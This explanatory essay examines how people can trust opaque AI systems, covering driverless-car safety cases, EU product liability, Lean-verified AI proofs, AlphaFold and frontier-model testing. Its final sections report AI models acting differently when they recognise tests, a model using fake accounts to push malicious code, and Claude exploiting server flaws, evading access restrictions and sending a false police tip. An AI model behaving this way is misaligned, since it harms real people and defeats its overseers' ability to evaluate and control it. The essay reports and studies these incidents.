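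Before releasing new software, Waymo relies on simulation, test drives and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests cover only situations that somebody has thought to simulate. If engineers understood the neural network, they could judge which miles driven by earlier versions still counted as evidence about the new one. Without that understanding, they have to assume that a small change to the software causes only a small change in its driving, which is usually, but not always, true of neural networks.

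Waiting for better evidence would also cause harm. Waymo cites RAND research that found releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for nearly perfect ones.

### The Cruise accident

Waymo's main American competitor used to be Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, knocking her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked hard, but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then pulled over towards the kerb, as its designers had programmed it to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

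Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent later used the car's records to work out what had happened. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although one camera still showed her legs. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. More than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation for the company by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nobody at the meetings mentioned it. Cruise's representatives meant to rely on a video of the accident to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and they did not describe what the officials had missed. The company's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

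California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. EVwire cites the driverless-car consultant Brad Templeton, who argues that Cruise was not to blame for the first collision and that its dealings with regulators contributed greatly to its failure.

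A readable model might have prevented the dragging. The instruction to pull over after a collision was an ordinary rule people had written, and a careful reviewer could have asked what the car would do with a person underneath. As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, the reviewer would have needed to look in the right place. But a readable model would not have changed what Cruise told the officials. Its staff already knew what the car had done, and the officials could understand it as soon as they saw the whole video. California's regulator needed either an honest company or a reliable way to get the recording from a dishonest one.

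### A claim against a system nobody can explain

People injured by a driverless car may be unable to prove what traditional liability rules require for compensation. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of liability in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022). Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that someone was careless. Under strict liability, the victim need only prove that a dangerous activity caused the harm. Product liability falls in between, since the victim need not prove carelessness but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The researchers argue that an opaque network can make such proof excessively difficult, even for an expert with full access to the maker's documents, training data and logs, and they recommend easing the burden of proof.

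The European Union has now done so. Its new Product Liability Directive, numbered 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a law from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product at all. The new directive says that it is, whether the software comes inside a car or separately, and makes manufacturers answerable for defects that they introduce through later updates. (It exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity.)

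Suppose that in 2028 a driverless taxi, sold the year before, turns across a cycle lane and knocks down Ines, an invented cyclist. She breaks her wrist and loses €9,000 in earnings. Her claim might go like this:

1. **Choosing whom to sue.** Ines can sue the company that made the car, the company that made its driving software, or both. If both are liable, either must pay her in full, and they can then argue about how to divide the cost.
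2. **Getting the evidence.** She gives the court a police report and a statement from a witness, which make her claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as video, logs, test results and reports of similar incidents. It can protect trade secrets, and can require the companies to present the material in a form that she can understand.
3. **Showing a defect.** The logs show that the car detected Ines three seconds before the crash and gave a 94% probability that she would stop. Nobody can say why. Under the old law this might have ended her case.
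4. **Using a presumption.** The court must presume a defect if the companies withhold evidence, if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Even if none of these applies, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Ines shows that what she alleges is likely. The directive's preamble adds that she need not explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove.
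5. **Hearing the defence.** The companies can try to rebut the presumption, for example with video showing that Ines rode through a red light.

The companies will probably also point to their safety record. If their cars injure 82% fewer people than human drivers do, the companies may argue that the product is as safe as anyone could expect. That record is relevant but not conclusive, because the legal question is whether the car provided the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a car with an excellent average record could still regularly make dangerous turns across cycle lanes. Courts have not yet had to decide how much weight to give such figures.

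A manufacturer also escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, when the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company might argue that its model was too opaque for anyone to find a flaw among billions of weights. This defence should fail if ordinary testing would have exposed the flaw, because testers can discover that a car turns into cyclists without knowing why. The directive lets member states exclude the defence under certain conditions, so the outcome may depend on the country.

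Ines may never need to sue a manufacturer. In Germany, for instance, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for the injuries it causes, regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance pays. The insurer could then bring the product claim against the manufacturer, with more money and better experts than Ines has.

The directive makes the company bear the cost when nobody can interpret the model, but it does not require that anyone can. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records and, where possible, to understand their own systems. It is also strong evidence against the premise that the law will not permit systems nobody can explain. Ines still has to show that a defect is likely, and she will need the logs and perhaps an expert to read them.

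### Careful drivers in Britain, and fault claims in Europe

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses several of the problems raised by Waymo's statistics and by Cruise. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. An authorised company must be responsible for how each vehicle drives, and a person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if the hidden danger leads to a death or serious injury. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of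 2027.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a careless act had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

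Ines loses little by this, because the Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. Someone who is refused a loan because of a faulty scoring model, or investigated because a welfare model flagged them without good reason, must still rely on data protection and equality law, or prove fault under national rules that predate such models.

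### What money cannot repair

The woman the Cruise taxi dragged reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. That much money can pay for care and replace lost earnings, but it cannot undo an injury or a death. Liability prevents harm only to the extent that the prospect of paying makes companies more careful, and a company may decide that occasional settlements cost less than a delay.

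Liability also does not deal with dangers that have not yet injured anyone. The children in Austin have no claim for damages, because the cars that passed their buses did not hit them. Only a regulator can act at that stage, and it has to notice the problem first. The problem is more urgent than one human driver misjudging a stopped bus, because a fault in shared software can cause the same mistake in thousands of cars at once.

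The people harmed can also be different from the people who benefit. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars were in about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, but 183 crashes still injured someone. Some of those people would have been unharmed if humans had been driving. Many of the injured were pedestrians, cyclists or occupants of other cars, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car. They or their families may want to know why the crash happened and whether another like it will happen. Investigators can usually establish what the car detected and did, but they may not be able to explain a mistake that arose inside a neural network.

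## Machine-checked proofs and protein structures: checking the answer instead of the system

Nobody can check each decision of a driverless car before the car acts, so the case for using the cars rests on their record. With some other AI systems, a person or a program can check the output before anyone uses it. If the check is reliable, it doesn't matter how the system found the answer or how often it has been wrong.

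The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a program that nobody understands produces 300 names, a clerk can look up the 44,850 pairs among them (300 × 299 / 2) and confirm that the answer is right if all the pairs are friends.

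Mathematical proofs are similar, because finding one can take decades but checking one is routine if every step is written out. In the autumn of 2026, AI models began to prove famous conjectures in a form that computers could check.

### Two formulas that differ only in their signs

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI published a proof of its own later the same day. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for a grid with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9:

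determinant = 45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0

permanent = 45 + 84 + 96 + 105 + 72 + 48 = 450

Each formula adds up products that contain one number from every row and column, such as 1 × 5 × 9 = 45, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in several thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning no method whose number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the number of rows, *n*.

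Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in Anthropic's paper. For some positive constant *c*, and with logarithms to base 2, the permanent needs at least about this many steps when *n* is large:

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so the total eventually overtakes n³, n¹⁰ and every other fixed power. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker, but it also overtakes every fixed power. Neither proof settles the better-known P versus NP question, because computers can do more with numbers than add and multiply them.

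Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that no human mathematician had checked the proof when the company released it. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the proof came with about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and OpenAI's proof came with about 440,000. A computer could check each step of the proof even though the model that found it was opaque.

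### What Lean does with a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that Lean needs to see all of them. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The second line is the proof. The word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, means that the two sides are the same once Lean has applied the definitions. The check goes like this:

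1. Lean looks up the definition of addition, which has two clauses: a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1.
2. By the first clause, n + 0 becomes n.
3. Lean compares n with n and accepts the proof.

If the theorem had been n + 1 = n, the comparison would have failed and Lean would have reported an error. Even 0 + n = n needs a longer proof, because neither clause applies directly when the number on the right is unknown. But the two lines above cover infinitely many numbers, which no finite series of tests could do.

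In a longer proof, search programs or an AI model may produce many of the steps. Nobody has to trust these tools, because Lean translates their output into a simple internal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that relying on a proof requires trusting only the kernel that checked it.

Kernels can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in these bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked. Lean's developers recommend running each proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

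### What people still have to read

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. One natural way to write it in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

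People would discover that mistake, since nobody could prove the false version. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem becomes true but applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Readers can also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Anyone who knows Lean can find the gap by reading the Lean statement, while an account of how the model worked would not have exposed it.

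The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with many consequences for prime numbers, received a fuller check. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
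2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the vetted statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Someone must also check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, because an author who could add any axiom could prove anything. The placeholder `sorry` poses a similar danger. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal. Lean can list all the assumptions behind a theorem, including any use of `sorry`. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

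The people who checked the result had to read only one short statement and the definitions behind it, not all 17 million lines, which nobody could have read in a day. This kind of check is harder when the definitions are new. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand one company's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

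### Correct, but hard to learn from

Mathematicians disagree about how much such proofs are worth. Thomas Hales, who led a project that took about 20 work-years to formalise his sphere-packing proof, values mathematics above all for its reliability. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he notes that AI now does this kind of work in days. Scott Aaronson considers Lean's check stricter than anything a journal would normally demand. Fortnow argued in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that few referees are willing to check long, specialised proofs, and that a proof checker would let them concentrate on whether the result deserves publication. Mitchell Taylor uses Lean in his own research, and his *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how colleagues can do the same.

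Others worry that a certificate can establish a theorem without helping people understand it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan fears that "brilliant results accumulate while fewer people" are able or motivated to understand them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He does not consider himself to know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Experts in formal proof have reservations too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large coordinated effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

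In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking a proof without understanding it. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours verifying every step of a new proof but had no answer when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. He tells this story partly to defend the AI-written papers, since people also write unreadable proofs, and he has given up on some of those and trusted the authors.

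The damage to understanding may be temporary. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared, Fortnow and Aaronson could both say that the proofs ended with diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch predicts that people will eventually produce enlightening versions of such proofs, and mentions that Claude has already rewritten one of OpenAI's papers more clearly. This does not fully answer Sadhukhan's concern about whether people will still want to do the work. But those who do would need to study the proof, because they would probably not learn why the permanent is hard to compute from an account of Claude's internal computations.

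### AlphaFold and the experiments

Science has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to know because it largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes. DeepMind has published the method, but nobody can follow in detail how the network gets from a particular sequence to a shape.

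The main test was CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists have worked out but not yet published. They then lay each prediction over the measured structure and calculate a score:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 75, 90, 97 and 100 would score their average, 90.5. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4.

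A biologist with a new protein needs to know how reliable AlphaFold's prediction is for that protein, as well as its track record on others. AlphaFold therefore gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted structure immediately around it would match an experiment. A score above 90 is very high, and one below 50 often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. A second score estimates the error in the position of one part relative to another. It is needed because two halves of a protein can each have excellent scores on the first measure while the predicted angle between them is little more than a guess.

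These scores come from the same opaque network as the predictions, so they are not independent checks, and their value depends on comparisons with experiments. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data and found that many matched remarkably well. But roughly a tenth of the highest-confidence predictions had errors large enough to mislead detailed work such as drug design. The team recommended treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

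AlphaFold also tends to give a single shape for proteins that switch between several. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters tried it on mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt a protein's structure, and the predicted shapes hardly changed. This is probably because AlphaFold relies heavily on comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, and changing one amino acid barely affects that comparison. So users with even a rough idea of how the model works can see where to be careful, although it took experiments to show that the problem was real.

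AlphaFold has brought considerable benefits. DeepMind and a European laboratory have published its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists have used its predictions to interpret blurred images of the nuclear pore, a huge structure that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus.

Researchers can often check an AlphaFold prediction with a simpler test than a full experiment. Otherwise, AlphaFold would save little time. In 2024, Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and its collaborators used AlphaFold to search for sperm proteins that might fit together. The results suggested that a protein called Tmem81 joins two others already known to matter for fertilisation. The researchers tested the idea without first measuring the whole structure, by breeding male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81, and found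 that these males were infertile.

### Finding an idea and justifying it

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede explains why opacity did so little harm in cases like this. He applies an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A scientist can take an idea from an opaque model as freely as from a dream, since the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. Opacity becomes a problem when the model's output is the evidence.

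One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from a list of others, and a post-hoc explanation method identified three that mattered most. The mathematicians turned this hint into a conjecture, found it was false, corrected it and proved the new version. Their proof does not depend on the network or the explanation.

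However, scientists do not always keep the two contexts apart. They will never test most of AlphaFold's 200 million structures, and someone who uses thousands of them as data relies on the network for justification. The model's opacity then matters again, and that person needs its track record and confidence scores.

Astronomers face a harder version of this problem because they cannot get a closer look at a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but it has so few that many different images fit the same data. Analysis of observations made in 2018 took until 2024, and Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, consider whether machine learning could speed up such work. They conclude that astronomers should trust an opaque method only where other methods independently check its results, and that there is then little need to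 make the method explainable.

They are more worried about the computer simulations of hot gas that astronomers use to interpret observations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Scientists do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail, and a learning system that depended on them could reproduce their errors. A second method based on the same simulations could make the same errors, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

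Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, put less faith in testing, because it is unclear when tests are numerous and varied enough. They want trustworthy explanations, which they say require each explanation method to give consistent results in similar cases and different methods to agree. They add that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so each must first be shown to be consistent on its own.

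Even a perfect explanation of a model might not explain the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish reliability, which is whether a model's predictions match what happens, from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model. Neither establishes that the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts. A quartz watch can keep the same time as a mechanical one, but a perfect description of its crystal and battery would not explain how a spring drives the mechanical watch. Similarly, a complete account of AlphaFold might not reveal how proteins fold inside a cell. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses if other evidence supports them, but cannot show by themselves how nature works. For many scientific purposes, then, understanding the model would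 not remove the need for experiments.

### When a check can replace understanding

An independent check can substitute for understanding the model if it takes less effort than the task, covers everything that matters and comes before the output can do harm. Lean meets all three conditions for a theorem, provided people have read the statement. One of the independent checkers went through the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under 28 minutes.

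How much work checking takes can depend on which answer the system gives. If the Facebook program reports that no 300 users are all friends, the clerk has nothing to look up. Similarly, a lawyer can quickly read a judgment that an AI model cites, but she would have to repeat the search to confirm that no other judgment contradicts it.

A check can be accurate but cover too little. A payroll program may calculate every salary correctly and pass its tests while also sending copies of the payslips to a stranger. Someone who could read the program might notice what the tests missed. Similarly, a biologist may confirm the shape of a protein and still not know whether a drug designed to fit it will poison the patient, which is why medicines also go through clinical trials.

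Timing is the hardest condition to meet when an AI system acts by itself. If it deletes the only copy of a company's records, a check the next morning will find the mistake too late to recover them. The company can make the system ask permission before doing anything that can't be undone, so that a person can check the proposal first. This helps only if that person can tell a bad proposal from a good one, and the recruiters and hotel-review readers often could not.

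Long-term advice cannot be held back in this way. A woman of 30 who asks a model how to save for retirement can check the fees and the arithmetic immediately, but she may not find out whether the plan was good until she is 65. Until then, she has to judge it by the reasons for it and how similar plans have turned out for others.

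## Releasing language models on the evidence of behavioural tests

More than a billion people use AI models that nobody fully understands, which is a serious problem for the claim that models must always be understood before society can benefit from them. Popularity alone does not prove a benefit, but controlled studies have measured some benefits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, patients did not report clearly better recoveries, and OpenAI staff took part in the research.

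In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand students in Turkish secondary schools. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A second version gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers. It raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The researchers found the harm by setting an exam and largely prevented it by changing the chatbot's instructions. An explanation of GPT-4's network would not have helped much, because the harm came from how students used the answers.

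Other harms are harder to attribute to a model. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT helped these people, harmed them or made no difference.

Researchers can study such effects because they happen often enough to count. Before releasing a more capable model, a developer also has to judge whether the model might do something rare and disastrous, without waiting for enough cases to measure the risk.

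### How Anthropic cleared Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers usually publish a long document about a model's tests, called a system card, with each frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and will not perform certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

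Capability tests show what a model could do if it tried, or if a user asked. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the new card, which covers areas including biological threats, hacking and the automation of AI research. A low score is reassuring whatever the model's inclinations, unless the model failed on purpose. After a high score, testers may not know the upper limit of the model's abilities. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish how much more the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

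Testers also create situations in which a model could complete its task by breaking a rule. For example, they might leave a password where the model can find it and see whether the model uses it to get past a restriction. Suppose an older model did this in 40 of 100 tests and a newer one in only three. Either training had greatly improved the model's behaviour, or the newer model was better at recognising that it was being tested.

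Outside evaluators also assess models, usually in little time. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But Jones reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so.

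The developer then has to combine all this into a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo also prepares. The 5.2 card updates Anthropic's existing assessment of the risk instead of starting again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the full argument about misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims that its makers did not intend. It consists of eight claims:

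1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the model everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
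6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made the model misaligned is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Several kinds of evidence are better than one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose that experience with earlier models and tests of the current one would each miss a badly misaligned model half the time. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss it only a quarter of the time. But if such a model behaved well whenever people examined it, and earlier ones had done the same, both kinds of evidence could fail together, and the chance of missing the problem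 would still be a half. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Why a clean record proves less than it does for a car

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without doing anything dangerous. A tester can then be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule used for driverless cars, that the rate of dangerous behaviour is below one in a thousand. This limit applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there as it did in the tests.

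A product may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, if it is trained on large amounts of text about AI testing and then rewarded for good behaviour in situations that resemble tests.

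The effect on the evidence can be calculated for the worst case. Let *n* be the number of tests and *r* the share that the model recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises one. Let *q* be the rate at which it does something dangerous when it does not suspect a test. Its overall rate in the tests is then q × (1 − r). After a clean record, the tester knows only that this product is probably below 3/n:

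q × (1 − r) < 3/n

q < 3 / (n × (1 − r))

The table applies this to 3,000 clean tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Upper limit on *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

If people gave the model a million tasks a day and it took them all for real, it could take up to 1,000 dangerous actions a day at the limit in the first row, and up to 25,000 at the limit in the 96% row. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero in both cases. If the model recognised 96% of tests, the tester would need 75,000 clean tests to bring the limit back to 0.1%. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

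The calculation rests on the generous assumption that the 120 unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real work. A tester may not know which tests those are, and they may be the simplest ones, with the least opportunity for harm.

### Two figures for one model

The 96% in the table was measured, but it measures something slightly different. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can believe it is being tested without acting differently. The figure also comes from one institute's tests, and other tests may be more or less convincing.

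Knowing how often the model also suspects a test during ordinary use would help to interpret its test results. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, it would usually behave as it does when tested, and the results would be a fair guide to most of its work. If it did so in only 1%, the results would reveal little about the other 99%.

Anthropic goes further and measures how awareness of being tested affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%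 for Opus 5. These figures cannot be compared directly with AISI's 96%, which comes from different tests and a looser criterion.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A reader who knows that 43% of the transcripts are affected still cannot correct the results for it.

A model may behave better if it thinks somebody is watching, but it may also take more risks if it thinks nothing around it is real. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In July AISI gave the model a hacking exercise, with live internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people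 and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, but to a lesser degree. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's written reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that attacked real people would do the same damage if it mistakenly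 believed they were simulated.

Newer models did better in this situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Either explanation would produce the same good score, so repeating the test would not settle the matter. Testers would need a situation that the model cannot tell from real work, or reliable evidence from inside the network.

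### A tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed smaller incidents on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

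IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes a message about a homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent through a form on a police website: "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area, and left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic did not name the police department or the other organisations, partly at their request, but it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

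Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal, and the cases themselves much less serious than the attacks on outside systems that it had disclosed in July and September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how the company searched its records and found four of those more serious incidents. In each, Claude was running in an exercise built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

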